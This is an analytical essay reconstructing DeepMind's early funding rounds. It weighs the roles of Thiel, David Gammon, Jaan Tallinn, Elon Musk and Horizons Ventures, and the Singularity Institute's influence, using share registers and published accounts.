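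Hassabis argued that researchers, the resource that mattered most, were cheaper in London. Europe had many good ones whom the large American companies were not yet trying to hire, and he thought DeepMind could recruit them "under the radar". He was right about recruitment. According to Hodson, many of the early staff came from Europe and worked in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL. The founders were in a weak position on price, but Thiel evidently wanted the deal too, and he invested even though the company stayed in London.

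### Why Thiel invested

Thiel has a reputation for backing ideas that other investors dislike, and Mallaby counts this among his reasons for investing in DeepMind. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Thiel was comfortable with the investment in 2010 partly because it was so contrarian, and by late 2012 he had decided against investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found the complaint about being mainstream "bizarre", since hardly anyone would have called AGI mainstream in 2012. But if Thiel lost interest as the idea became less unpopular, that suggests its unpopularity had attracted him. This preference has a sound commercial reason, because a company's shares are cheaper when few people bid for them.

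DeepMind's shares were certainly cheap. An investor who will either make 51 times his money or lose all of it breaks even on average if the chance of success is about one in fifty. Thiel only needed to think that DeepMind had a small chance of becoming very valuable, perhaps because a larger company would want its researchers. He didn't need to believe that it would build AGI, or even that it would probably survive. The Singularity Institute had no part in the low price or in Thiel's liking for unpopular bets. He had already made the same kind of bet on Facebook.

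These motives explain why the strangeness of the proposal did not put Thiel off, but not why he chose AGI over all the other unpopular ideas that people brought him. His existing interest in AI explains that choice better, and the institute had some part in that interest. He had funded it for five years, so unlike most investors, he did not need anyone to explain AGI to him or persuade him that serious people worked on it.

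Yet Thiel did not share the institute's main worry. According to Hodson, he said in his talk at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear about the future was that the singularity would take too long to come. He thought the world needed new technology to escape economic decline, and he was less afraid of a robot uprising. Hodson judged that Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did. These views gave Thiel a reason to fund a company that would bring AGI sooner, whereas the institute's research was meant to make sure that nobody built it before it was safe. If Yudkowsky's circle influenced him, it was by making AGI seem possible and close. Its arguments about the danger gave him no reason to invest, except perhaps in founders who took that danger seriously, as Legg did.

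The institute probably contributed most to Thiel's opinion of the founders. With no results to assess, he had to judge the people. The institute had endorsed them through Legg's prize, the places on the programme and Yudkowsky's introduction. Hassabis also had a successful video game and well-known research on memory, which anyone could check, and he was unusually persuasive in person. David Silver, a leading DeepMind researcher, told Mallaby that colleagues called this his "Jedi mind trick" because Hassabis told people what they were going to believe, and they believed it. The LessWrong reviewer saw no sign of this charisma, but Thiel was only one of several people who gave Hassabis money for a plan that experts had dismissed.

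Hassabis had to meet Thiel in person before he could persuade him. Hodson reported that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit and that the lecture was an "alibi" for getting one minute with Thiel. If that is accurate, the organisers gave out places less readily than Legg's old friendships might suggest.

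## David Gammon, other British backers and the investors who refused

In 2010 Hassabis and Suleyman also pitched to a British angel investor, David Gammon, who said he was ready to invest if his wife, an artist, and their three teenage sons agreed. Blockworks, following Mallaby, reports that the founders had to visit Gammon's home and explain the company to the family. Gammon warned Hassabis that he wouldn't get the vote of the youngest son, Cameron, unless he could make him understand it. "Can you imagine going to pitch to a fourteen-year-old?" Hassabis asked Mallaby. "I mean, I'm a serious scientist." The family voted unanimously to invest.

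Gammon has no known connection with the Singularity Institute, so his investment is the best evidence of whether DeepMind could raise money outside the AI-risk network.

### Gammon and his money

Gammon spent seventeen years in investment banking and in 2002 founded Rockspring, a family-owned angel investment company. According to *David Gammon HonFREng*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's profile of him as an honorary fellow, Rockspring has invested in 32 start-ups, and Gammon has often taken a post in them. He chaired Frontier Developments, a computer games company, and was a director of DeepMind.

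The profile also credits him with a "personal passion for computing and artificial intelligence". If he had that passion before 2010, he needed no help from Yudkowsky's circle to take an AI company seriously. But the profile was written after the sale to Google, when anyone who had backed DeepMind had good reason to mention AI. Cambridge Angels' *David Gammon*, a page from a group of angel investors, has the same phrase, so the wording probably comes from Gammon himself.

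The Blockworks account begins when Gammon is already willing to invest and does not cover how he met Hassabis. They could have met through the computer games industry, where Hassabis had worked for about a decade, although Gammon may have joined Frontier only after 2010. They could also have met through Cambridge, where Hassabis had studied and several of Gammon's companies were based. Companies House lists Tom Pickthorn, a solicitor with an address in Hills Road, Cambridge, as DeepMind's first director, from September to December 2010. The three founders were based in London and had no obvious need for a Cambridge solicitor, so someone with contacts in Cambridge probably recommended one. That could have been Gammon, but Hassabis may also have known people there from his student days.

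The size of Gammon's investment isn't public. By Hodson's figures, the investors other than Founders Fund put in about £600,000 in total, so Gammon invested at most that and probably much less. Each £100,000 bought roughly 3% of the company at the first-round price. It would have been worth about £5m at the time of the sale if Gammon earned the 5,000% return that Hodson reported for early investors.

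Some of the money may not have been Gammon's own. According to Cambridge Angels, the Rockspring subsidiary Rockspring Nominees holds shares for Rockspring, family and friends. That makes the vote at his home seem less eccentric, since his wife and sons may have been deciding what to do with money that was partly theirs.

### Before or after Thiel

If Gammon committed to investing before Thiel showed any interest, DeepMind had found an investor outside the network because of its own plan. If he committed later, he may have been following a famous investor.

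Mallaby places the family pitch in 2010 and the Founders Fund investment in December of that year. He also writes that founders who refused to humour people like Gammon might have raised nothing. That would be an odd claim if DeepMind already had a signed agreement for $2.3m, so Gammon probably said yes before Founders Fund signed. But Thiel had shown interest at a meeting in August, and by Hassabis's account had already decided to invest. The family pitch could have come before that meeting or in the four months after it.

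The company register doesn't show who promised money first. Gammon and Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner, became directors on the same day, 23 February 2011, two days before the company issued most of its new shares. The lawyers evidently completed the whole round together, as they usually do.

If the family pitch took place in the autumn, Hassabis would have had every reason to mention that Thiel, the first outside investor in Facebook, wanted to buy a large part of DeepMind. This would have reassured Gammon that somebody with a good record had looked at the plan and liked it, and that his own smaller investment would not go into a company that couldn't afford to hire anyone. Gammon's decision to invest would then be weak evidence that DeepMind could have raised money without Thiel.

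If the pitch took place in the spring or early summer, Gammon decided independently, and his decision may even have helped persuade Thiel, who doubted that a big technology company could grow in Britain. Gammon was a former banker who knew the country, so his willingness to invest would have helped answer that doubt. But an early promise from one angel investor would show only that DeepMind could attract a few hundred thousand pounds in Britain. It would still be unclear who would have led a £2m round.

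### Two claims to credit

Hassabis told Mallaby, "I couldn't have got this off the ground without David Gammon." Thiel more often gets that kind of credit. Business Insider India, for example, called his money DeepMind's "first major investment", a fair description, since it made up about 70% of the round.

Both men could have been indispensable if DeepMind needed both sums to start, which depends on the smallest amount the founders could have started with. The table is based on the assumptions that the first round was £1.4m from Founders Fund and £600,000 from everyone else, and that nobody would have replaced a missing investor.

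| Smallest workable sum | Was Founders Fund's money necessary? | Was the other investors' money necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £600,000 | No | No |
| Between £600,000 and £1.4m | Yes | No |
| Between £1.4m and £2m | Yes | Yes |

Hassabis's statement about Gammon is literally true only in the upper part of the bottom row, because Gammon was one of several smaller investors. If he invested £200,000, his money was necessary only if the company could not have started with £1.8m. That is hard to believe, because £1.4m would have paid seven researchers £100,000 a year for two years, and plenty of companies start with less.

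Hassabis was more likely thinking of something besides the money. None of the three founders had a background in finance, and they were negotiating with an experienced American fund. Gammon had been a banker, and the Royal Academy of Engineering records that he served as acting finance chief of another technology company. Nosek's address in the register is in San Francisco, so Gammon was the only outside director who lived in the same country as the company. Gammon left the board on 23 December 2011, the day Legg and Suleyman joined it, just as the second round began. His ten months on the board fit the role of someone who helps a company get started and then steps down.

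If Gammon was the first person to say yes, he may also have kept the founders going while they waited for Thiel, which would explain "off the ground". Or Hassabis may have been being polite, because he went straight on to complain about the teenager, and people often praise a benefactor before complaining about him.

### Humayun Sheikh and the other early shareholders

Humayun Sheikh, a British entrepreneur who later founded the AI and blockchain company Fetch.ai, is often described as a founding investor in DeepMind, mostly in his own business biographies. The term has no legal meaning and could describe someone who invested before the first round, bought a few shares in it, or received shares in return for other help.

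The Companies House register doesn't directly support the claim. It lists every director and secretary DeepMind has had, seventeen appointments in all, and Sheikh is not among them. This is weak evidence against him, because most angel investors never join the board. DeepMind's annual return made up to 23 September 2011 is a better test because it includes a full list of shareholders. Anyone who bought shares in February and still held them in his own name should appear there, but an investor who used a nominee company like Gammon's would not.

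Someone besides the three founders may also have held shares from the beginning. Startup-Book's reconstruction of the ownership lists "3 or 4 main cofounders". Hassabis began with about 80%, so the others shared about a fifth. A fourth early holder could have been a friend who lent money, an adviser or a first employee, and linking that person to Sheikh would be guesswork.

How much the British backers invested matters more to the question of credit than who they were. Even if Sheikh and several others invested alongside Gammon, their combined contribution was still about £600,000. More names would show that several British investors had each judged the company worth a risk, but not that any of them could have replaced Founders Fund.

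### The investors who refused

Tremendous' *why almost every investor passed on deepmind* (2026), a post on an angel investor's blog, gives the broadest account of the refusals. According to the blogger, Hassabis pitched "countless investors" and almost all of them said no. The post names none of them, and its strongest evidence is a remark by Hassabis that "finding initial funding for this was very hard".

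The blogger lists four good reasons to refuse: DeepMind had no product, no revenue, no path to revenue, and a founder without experience. These are his own reasons, written sixteen years later, not a report of what anyone told Hassabis. They still have some value because he looks at a couple of thousand start-ups a year and admits that he would have turned DeepMind down too. An investor applying ordinary rules would probably have refused as well.

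His fourth reason is wrong, since Hassabis had run Elixir Studios for seven years. A careful investor might have found that record more worrying than inexperience. According to Hodson, Elixir staked its future on *Republic: The Revolution*, an ambitious political simulation that proved too hard to program. The studio released a cut-down version to lukewarm reviews, and other games flopped. Five years after closing Elixir, Hassabis was asking for money for a far more ambitious project.

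Startup-Book's statement that few venture capitalists would consider investing in DeepMind comes from an unnamed article, and Mallaby's view comes partly from long conversations with Hassabis. The evidence for widespread refusal therefore depends heavily on Hassabis's memory. He has no obvious reason to invent the refusals, but he might overstate their number, because a founder's story is more impressive when more investors doubted him.

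It would help to know how many investors he asked. If he pitched to fifty and only Thiel and Gammon agreed, another fifty pitches might have produced one or two more backers. If he pitched to five and then spent his year preparing for Thiel, he had hardly tried other investors. And if all the investors who refused did so for the same reason, such as the lack of a product, asking similar investors would have been a waste of time.

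### How much other money there was

Mallaby's judgement that "there was no other capital available" can't mean that Britain had no venture capital. Tech.eu's *UK startup funding in 2011* credits Index Ventures and Octopus Ventures with eight British investments each and Accel with five. Seven other investors on its list made between four and six each, and the year's largest rounds were worth tens of millions of euros.

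Some of that money went to difficult science. Oxford Nanopore Technologies, which was developing a new way to read DNA, raised €28m in April 2011, roughly twelve times DeepMind's first round, though it was still years from selling its machine. Its investors could see what it would eventually sell and who would buy it, whereas Hassabis had no such product in mind. These figures are also for 2011, and they don't show whether any of these funds heard his pitch.

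Mallaby also calls Britain a relative "start-up desert", according to Beauhurst's review of his book. But the review uses the phrase to describe Britain when Hassabis first became an entrepreneur. He started Elixir in 1998, so the phrase is poor evidence about Britain in 2010.

A narrower version of Mallaby's judgement still holds. Britain had angels who would risk modest sums on DeepMind and funds that could invest large ones, but no known British investor was willing to risk a large sum on the company.

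### Grants, games and a later start

Hassabis and Legg both had research posts at UCL and could have stayed in academia, where a grant could have paid for a few more years of work on learning and memory. But grant committees rely on other researchers' opinions, and one prominent researcher had called Hassabis's idea nonsense. The two men could have left AGI out of the application, as Legg's acquaintances left it out of their papers, but they would still have had a small academic group, without the freedom to hire quickly or put everyone on one problem.

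Hassabis also had friends in the games industry. *Theme Park* had sold 15 million copies, by Hodson's count, and its lead designer, Peter Molyneux, had sold a later studio to Microsoft in 2006. Someone like Molyneux could have afforded an angel investment, but a games publisher would have wanted a game, which would have taken programmers away from the research. Hassabis had already tried to pursue large ideas through a games studio, Elixir. Charles Matthews, who taught him Go at Cambridge, believed he had founded it only to learn how to manage a company.

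The remaining choice was to wait. Hassabis said he had known that DeepMind would have the field to itself "for about four or five years" (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). If he really believed that in 2010, he could have accepted a year's delay to search longer for investors. The quiet period turned out to be shorter than that, ending soon after the neural-network results of 2012.

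If DeepMind had been founded later, it could not have counted on the capital available in London today. Hassabis told the same audience that American investors and technology companies came to the city after DeepMind and a few others had succeeded there, so some of that capital arrived because DeepMind had started in 2010.

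## Jaan Tallinn's investment in the later rounds

DeepMind began selling shares again in the winter of 2011–12, about ten months after its first round closed. One of the buyers was an investment fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of the internet telephone service Skype. He was the second rich donor to the Singularity Institute to invest in the company, after Thiel, but he came to it by a different route.

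### From Skype to Yudkowsky

Tallinn was born in Soviet Estonia in 1972, trained in physics, and ran a computer games company before he worked on Skype. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he cashed in his shares after eBay bought Skype in 2005. In 2007, while looking for something new to do, he came across Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted that human civilization would end within thirty years, once machines had overtaken human intelligence.

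Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand articles and posts, many of them on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he wrote a program to collect them, put them in chronological order, and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Tallinn then spent most of a year reading them.

Tallinn was convinced by the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which machines design ever better machines until people can no longer turn them off. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, a conversation at an effective altruism conference, he said he had tested the arguments of "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute" by looking for a bug, as a programmer would in code. He emailed Yudkowsky, and in March 2009 the two talked for four hours. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*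 (2023) places the meeting in a San Francisco airport restaurant, while Popular Science places it in a Panera Bread in Millbrae, the town next to the airport. Tallinn found no flaws in the arguments and gave the institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that investing in DeepMind first aroused Tallinn's fears about AI. The dates rule that out, because Tallinn met Yudkowsky eighteen months before DeepMind was a registered company. The institute's ideas had therefore already given him a reason to look for AI companies. Kahn also calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor reported that he offered to support its safety research and in the end put no money in.

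### The meeting with Hassabis

The institute had introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, but Tallinn described approaching Hassabis himself. "I actually had to walk up to Demis at a conference," he said in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in April 2023. They started talking and eventually became friends. He didn't name the conference, but he told Manifold that he had known Hassabis since about 2011.

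The conference may have been a Singularity Summit. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn in 2018 and 2023, recalled in 2018 that they had first met eight years earlier and that Tallinn had given a talk at a Summit. Taken literally, that means 2010, the year Hassabis and Legg spoke. If Tallinn approached Hassabis there, he knew about the founders' plans before the first round and chose not to invest in it. But Labenz may have been rounding, and Tallinn's own date is a year later, when the first round had closed or was about to close. Tallinn could also have meant a conference with no link to the institute.

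Semafor reported that Tallinn met many of the leading people in AI through the institute, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, but it doesn't say that he met Hassabis that way. Someone in Yudkowsky's circle could still have recommended Hassabis to Tallinn. Legg is an obvious candidate, since people there had known him for a decade, but Tallinn doesn't explain in his interviews how he came to know Legg. The available evidence suggests that the institute got Tallinn interested in AI, that he may have met Hassabis at one of its events, and that he approached Hassabis himself.

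### The second round

In a forum reply, Tallinn denied taking part in DeepMind's first round and said that his fund had invested in the second and third, ending up with about 1% of the company. He has often been grouped with Thiel as one of the people who got DeepMind started. Semafor called him "an early financial supporter", which is accurate because he bought shares before the sale to Google, but readers could easily take it to mean that he was there from the beginning. That mistake exaggerates the AI-risk network's role, because it counts two of the network's donors in the first round, when only one of them, Thiel, took part.

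The second round raised £15m, more than seven times as much as the first. The price had also risen steeply. DeepMind's valuation in this round isn't public, but the ownership figures set a lower limit on it.

After the first round, the founders and any other early holders had about 44% of the company. Around the time of the sale, the founders had about 31%. If they sold nothing in between, new shares had diluted their stake by three-tenths, so the shares issued after the first round made up about 30% of the company. If the second-round investors received all of those shares, they paid £15m for 30%, which valued DeepMind at £50m. Excluding the new cash, the existing shares were worth £35m, roughly ten times the first investors' £3.6m valuation less than a year earlier. If some of the new shares went to employees or third-round investors, as some surely did, the price had risen even more.

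The tenfold increase in DeepMind's price doesn't by itself show that the company had more investors than it needed. A company that can raise its price that much usually has more than one interested buyer, but DeepMind might have had a single enthusiastic one.

Who led the round is uncertain. Startup-Book names Thiel and Elon Musk as DeepMind's main or most famous investors but doesn't match them to rounds. Founders Fund's shareholding suggests that it didn't lead the round, even though it already had a seat on the board and knew the company well. Its stake fell from at least about 39% after the first round to 27% around the time of the sale, shrinking about as fast as the stakes of the founders, who weren't buying shares. If the fund had supplied most of the £15m, its percentage would have held steady or risen. It does seem to have bought more shares after the first round, but the reported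 return of 51 times suggests that it spent only about $1m on them. Most of the second round must have come from somebody else, most likely Musk and the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures.

### What 1% was worth and what it cost

At a sale price of £400m, Tallinn's 1% was worth £4m. The prices reported in the press would make it $4m to $6.5m. Founders Fund's holding was worth about 27 times as much as Tallinn's.

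The amount Tallinn's fund paid is not public. The two later rounds raised a total of £40m. He is unlikely to have paid more per share than Google did, so the sale price gives a reasonable upper limit on how much of that money came from him. The lower estimates in the table depend on how much of the company investors bought in the two rounds. The 30% figure is the estimate above for all shares issued after the first round, and the 20% figure assumes that a third of those shares went to employees.

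| Price he might have paid per share | Cost of a 1% stake | Share of the £40m |
|---|---|---|
| The same as Google | £4m | 10% |
| The average, if the two rounds sold 20% of the company | £2m | 5% |
| The average, if the two rounds sold 30% | £1.3m | 3% |

The answer is probably between 3% and 5%. Tallinn would have spent less if he bought mostly in the second round, when shares were presumably cheaper, and more if he bought mostly in the third. "About 1%" is also a rounded figure, and if the true figure were 1.4%, the number in every row would be two-fifths higher.

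Tallinn's fund invested after other people had taken the greatest risk, so it paid a higher price per share. At the first-round price, shares that ended up as 1% of DeepMind would have cost about £50,000.

### A voice and a place in the kitchen

Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that he invested in AI research companies more to gain some influence over what happened inside them than to make money, and that he hoped his reputation from Skype would help him get access. He believed the companies were building something dangerous and didn't want to speed them up, so he avoided large stakes and bought "just enough to have a voice", which is consistent with a holding of 1%.

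Tallinn made the same point in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). He had co-founded the institute to reduce the risk of human extinction. He said he had sometimes joked that he invested in AI companies so that he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, and that he had literally done so. In his experience, researchers were often more worried than their bosses. Someone respected by both AI developers and people worried about AI could get the two groups talking.

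Tallinn also became a director of DeepMind. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography, describes him as a former "investor director", which normally means a director who represents the investors on the board. A 1% shareholder can seldom demand such a seat, so the founders or the larger investors presumably wanted him there.

His other reason was that he thought other investors would fund the companies if he didn't. On the 2021 podcast, he said that people who asked why he funded AI if he feared it were assuming otherwise, which was "just not true", because "they will get money from others". But he could change whose money it was. A venture capital firm invests for pension funds, endowments and other clients, and it has a legal duty to seek the highest return for them. If a founder wanted to turn down a military contract on grounds of conscience, the firm might have to object. Tallinn was spending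 his own money and could agree to forgo the profit. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", and each share he bought was one that a profit-maximizing investor couldn't buy.

Tallinn's argument that his investment did no harm works only if investors were competing for a fixed number of shares, so that his £1m replaced £1m from someone else. If the company was struggling to find investors, his £1m was extra money for AI research. DeepMind's second round, in which the price rose tenfold, may well have been competitive. The argument is weakest for the third round, which nearly failed, because his money is more likely to have added to the total.

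Displacing other investors' money could not have achieved much at this scale. If Tallinn supplied 3% to 5% of the later money, at least 95% still came from other people, whatever their motives. A small stake could, however, serve his other reason for investing, the hope of being heard.

Tallinn's 2021 claim that others would have invested was about AI companies in general, and he made it after a decade of heavy investment in the field. It is not evidence about DeepMind in 2011. It does show how he would probably describe his own effect on DeepMind's funding, and he has a motive for that answer because it makes him less responsible for what the company went on to build.

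### Later doubts

By 2018, Tallinn preferred to support non-profit organizations. He argued in the fireside chat that an organization with two goals has to trade one off against the other, so a company that pursues both profit and the good of the world will not be the best at either. He also thought AGI companies had a strange business plan. They typically promised investors that they would make discoveries in fundamental AI research and then use them to beat their commercial rivals, but nobody would take seriously a start-up that proposed to do the same with fundamental physics. He said this "almost never works", and that the most capable groups had been in universities or in protected parts of rich companies. DeepMind, which he didn't mention by name, had gone from being an AGI start-up to being a protected part of a rich company when Google bought it.

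His doubts had grown by April 2023. He had helped organize an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, saying that the people running the companies were worried in private but avoided any public step that would deal with the problem. He had led Anthropic's first large round in 2021 with mixed feelings, because he welcomed a more careful laboratory but thought one more competitor might speed up the race.

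On Manifold in 2026, Tallinn said he had deliberately turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have conflicted with his work for the Future of Life Institute. He no longer claimed much power over companies he part-owned, and didn't think he could make them do anything they didn't want to do. He thought Hassabis's own plan for safety had been to build a comfortable lead over everyone else, then stop and use that lead to make AI safe. In his view, the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and others caught up. Anyone who had backed DeepMind in the hope that a cautious leader would stay ahead had lost that bet, and Tallinn himself had helped to fund one of the rivals. Asked about the effect of safety work more broadly, he said it was much easier to be sure of having an impact than to know whether the impact was good or bad.

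### Whether the rounds needed him

The second round would almost certainly have closed without Tallinn. His fund supplied only a few hundred thousand pounds of the £15m, and the price suggests healthy demand. Without that money, DeepMind would at worst have hired a few people later. Nothing indicates that he set the price or that larger investors were waiting for him to invest.

The third round is harder to judge because it was in trouble, and a small investor matters more when others are leaving. But even if Tallinn had bought his entire stake in that round at the price Google paid, he would have supplied £4m of the £25m, or 16%. His fund also bought in the second round, so he actually supplied less, probably well under 10%. Without him, DeepMind could have closed a slightly smaller round.

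Tallinn's reputation may have helped DeepMind as well as his money. In the 2018 conversation he described lending his "brand" to unfamiliar arguments so that people would take them seriously. By his account, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price had heard the case for AI risk many times but began to take it seriously only when someone with a practical reputation in software did. An investor unsure about DeepMind might plausibly have taken the company more seriously after seeing that its shareholders included one of the engineers behind Skype, then Europe's best-known internet company. But no investor has said that this happened, and DeepMind already had Thiel as a well-known backer when Tallinn invested.

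Tallinn's investment adds little to the institute's claim to credit for DeepMind's funding. Yudkowsky's writing probably led Tallinn to invest, since Tallinn says he bought into such companies because of the danger Yudkowsky had described. But even full credit for his investment would cover only perhaps £1m to £2m of the £42m that DeepMind raised, at a stage when other people were willing to pay ten times the original price.

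## Elon Musk, Horizons Ventures and the near-failure of the 2013 round

### From Founders Fund to Elon Musk

In 2012 Founders Fund invited Hassabis to speak at an event, and Elon Musk was in the audience. Luke Nosek, the fund's partner on DeepMind's board, introduced the two men afterwards. Musk ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Nosek knew him well. They had both been at PayPal, Founders Fund had invested in SpaceX in 2008, and Nosek sat on SpaceX's board.

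Hassabis then visited Musk at SpaceX. According to the *New York Times* article that described Thiel's party, Musk told him he wanted to settle Mars so that people could escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk had not considered that danger, and he soon invested. As with the chess remark to Thiel, Hassabis had picked the subject his listener cared about most. The danger he raised was also the Singularity Institute's main worry, which he could have heard about from Legg at any time since 2009. The institute's ideas may therefore have helped win Musk's money, though its staff had no part in the introduction.

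Musk held his shares through a trust. Pulse found 505,051 of them in the annual return, or 3.1% of the company. His stake was about three times Tallinn's and a ninth of Founders Fund's, and was worth $18.5m at a sale price of $600m.

The return doesn't show what Musk paid. Walter Isaacson says in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk* that Musk invested $5m to monitor what DeepMind was doing. At $9.90 a share, $5m buys 505,050.5 shares, which rounds up to exactly Musk's holding. A price one cent higher or lower would change the result by about 500 shares, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. But some other round sums fit equally well, such as $2.5m at $4.95 a share.

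If Yudkowsky's introduction brought in Thiel, it also led indirectly to Musk. The institute deserves less credit for this second step, because Nosek had his own reasons to help. His fund owned more than a quarter of DeepMind and would gain if the company found new investors. Most venture capital firms with a board seat would have done the same, though few could have called on Musk.

### Solina Chau

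Horizons Ventures invests the private money of Li Ka-shing, a Hong Kong billionaire who made his fortune in ports and property. According to Mallaby, Horizons' founder, Solina Chau, met Hassabis in 2012 and they quickly got on. Unusually for a technology investor, she was more interested in the science than in a timetable for products.

Chau has no known connection with the AI-risk network, and it is unclear who introduced her to Hassabis. It was most likely a business contact. Horizons, like Thiel, had invested in Facebook and Spotify, so Founders Fund could have put Chau and Hassabis in touch. Another possible link is Nick D'Aloisio, a London teenager who sold his news-summary app, Summly, to Yahoo in 2013. City A.M. named him as a DeepMind shareholder, and Horizons had been an early investor in Summly. Either he or Chau may have introduced the other to DeepMind.

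The second round was largely over by February 2012. If Hassabis met both Musk and Chau that year, neither is likely to have supplied most of the £15m, although their wealth makes them the obvious candidates. The round's largest investor therefore remains unidentified.

### How a $65m round shrank

For its third round, DeepMind wanted to raise $65m, about twenty times as much as in its first. According to Blockworks, its main selling point was the program that learned Atari games. Blockworks quotes Mallaby's remark that the potential investors "had grown up playing Atari". They could judge for themselves how well the program played. When DeepMind published the work in December 2013, the program had learned seven games with the same settings. It did better than all earlier methods on six of them and better than an expert human player on three.

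Founders Fund had promised $10m and was due to lead the round. When the round was nearly complete, Nosek telephoned Hassabis and Suleyman to say his partners no longer wanted to lead it. Thiel had come to think DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. In Mallaby's account, the partners were also uneasy about a company that had no product and showed no sign of wanting one. They had accepted this in 2010, but at a small fraction of the price.

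Losing Founders Fund as the lead investor was especially damaging. It was the largest shareholder and had a seat on the board, so it knew the company's finances and research better than any outsider. Other investors could reasonably suspect that it had found something wrong.

Suleyman turned to Chau, who had wanted more than the $2.5m of shares DeepMind originally offered her. She now invested $13.6m. In Mallaby's account, Founders Fund still contributed $9.2m, and the round closed at just over $25m, less than 40% of the target.

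| Investor | If the round had reached its target | At the close |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | $10m | $9.2m |
| Horizons Ventures | $2.5m | $13.6m |
| Everyone else | $52.5m | $2m to $3m |
| Total | $65m | Just over $25m |

On these figures, DeepMind missed out on less than $1m from Founders Fund and about $50m from other investors, an extreme case of investors waiting for a lead investor. The figures may overstate the loss, because $65m was a target and some of the "nearly complete" round may have consisted of loose promises. The founders may also have chosen to sell fewer shares once they had enough money to carry on.

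The last column leaves no room for $5m from Musk. He may have invested at the end of the second round, since DeepMind issued some shares as late as 12 March 2012, but he would have to have met Hassabis very early that year. If he did not invest then, one of the reported sums is wrong.

### Whether Founders Fund paid

Blockworks reports that the fund "reneged" on its $10m and that Hassabis found an investor to replace it, which suggests the fund paid nothing. Both versions come from Mallaby's book, and both could be true if the fund withdrew its promise and later agreed to follow Chau with a slightly smaller sum.

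The shareholdings are some evidence against a payment as large as $9.2m. After the first round, Founders Fund held about 47% of the shares that it and the founders owned between them, and it held the same proportion around the time of the sale. At roughly $10 a share, $9.2m would have bought more than 900,000 shares, a fifth of the fund's final holding, and the proportion should have risen. It could have ended at 47% only if it had started at about 41%. That would be possible if the first round raised £2.5m, which Startup-Book could just about have rounded down to £2m in its reconstruction.

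The 51-fold return that Hodson reported is evidence for the payment if it refers only to shares bought in the first round. In that case, those shares brought in about $115m of the fund's $164m, and shares it bought later brought in the other $49m. If the later shares cost $9.2m, they sold for about five times their cost in under a year, which is plausible because the sale price was several times what investors had recently paid.

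Founders Fund most likely gave up the lead but still paid most of what it had promised. The contributions of $13.6m and $9.2m also leave a believable remainder for small investors such as Tallinn. If the fund had paid nothing, those investors would have had to supply more than $11m between them.

### Dollars or pounds

Startup-Book puts the third round at £25m, while Mallaby puts it at just over $25m. At the 2013 exchange rate of about $1.55 to the pound, £25m was about $39m, more than 50% above Mallaby's figure. Mallaby also says DeepMind raised more than $50m in total before the sale, which can be used to check both figures.

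| Round | If the third round was $25m | If the third round was £25m |
|---|---|---|
| First, £2m | $3m | $3m |
| Second, £15m | $24m | $24m |
| Third | $25m | $39m |
| Total | $52m | $66m |

The dollar figure fits "more than $50m" much better. It also fits the contributions from Horizons and Founders Fund, which Mallaby gives in dollars. Startup-Book probably has the right number with the wrong currency sign.

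The third round therefore raised about £16m, and DeepMind raised about £33m in all, not the £42m in the reconstruction. This correction raises the first round's share of the total from 5% to 6%.

The smaller figure also supports Isaacson's account of Musk's investment. DeepMind issued roughly 4.9 million shares after its first round. If investors bought nearly all of them for the $49m raised in the second and third rounds, they paid an average of about $10 a share, close to the $9.90 a share Musk would have paid for his holding if he had invested $5m.

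### When the crisis happened

The crisis probably fell in the winter of 2012–13 or early the following spring. The date matters because it determines how much DeepMind had to show when it needed a new lead investor. Thiel had lost interest by late 2012. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists four allotments of shares in 2013, on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December, and the first three probably belong to the third round. On 19 June the company also gave notice of a new director, Bart Swanson, who was an adviser to Horizons Ventures, so Chau's money had evidently arrived by then.

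The December allotment seems to have been small. According to Blockworks, Hassabis made $136m from a sale at $650m, which is 20.9% of the price. He held exactly that percentage in Pulse's share count, which probably dates from September 2013, and a large issue of new shares in December would have reduced it. But this comparison is evidence only if Mallaby did not calculate the $136m from the same annual return.

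If the crisis came that early, investors were judging unpublished work, because the Atari paper appeared at least six months after the first shares of the round. Investors could watch a demonstration, but they could not yet ask other researchers to assess published results.

An early date also makes it harder to explain why, as Blockworks reports, DeepMind nearly missed payroll. The company had raised £15m only a year before. It had about fifty researchers in 2013 and fewer in 2012. Even at £200,000 per person, including computers and office space, fifty people would have cost £10m a year, so DeepMind should still have had enough money for several months. Perhaps its costs were higher, or the investors in the second round paid in instalments.

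Hassabis described the situation more mildly, telling Mallaby that getting close to running out of money was "deeply scary". A founder could say that with three or four months of cash left, because raising money usually takes at least that long and staff would start looking for other jobs before the last payday.

### What a replacement in 2013 says about 2010

DeepMind lost its lead investor in 2013 and found another, apparently within weeks. This is weak evidence that it could also have replaced Thiel in 2010, when it had none of the advantages it had by 2013: a laboratory full of researchers, a program that investors could watch playing games, and well-known shareholders.

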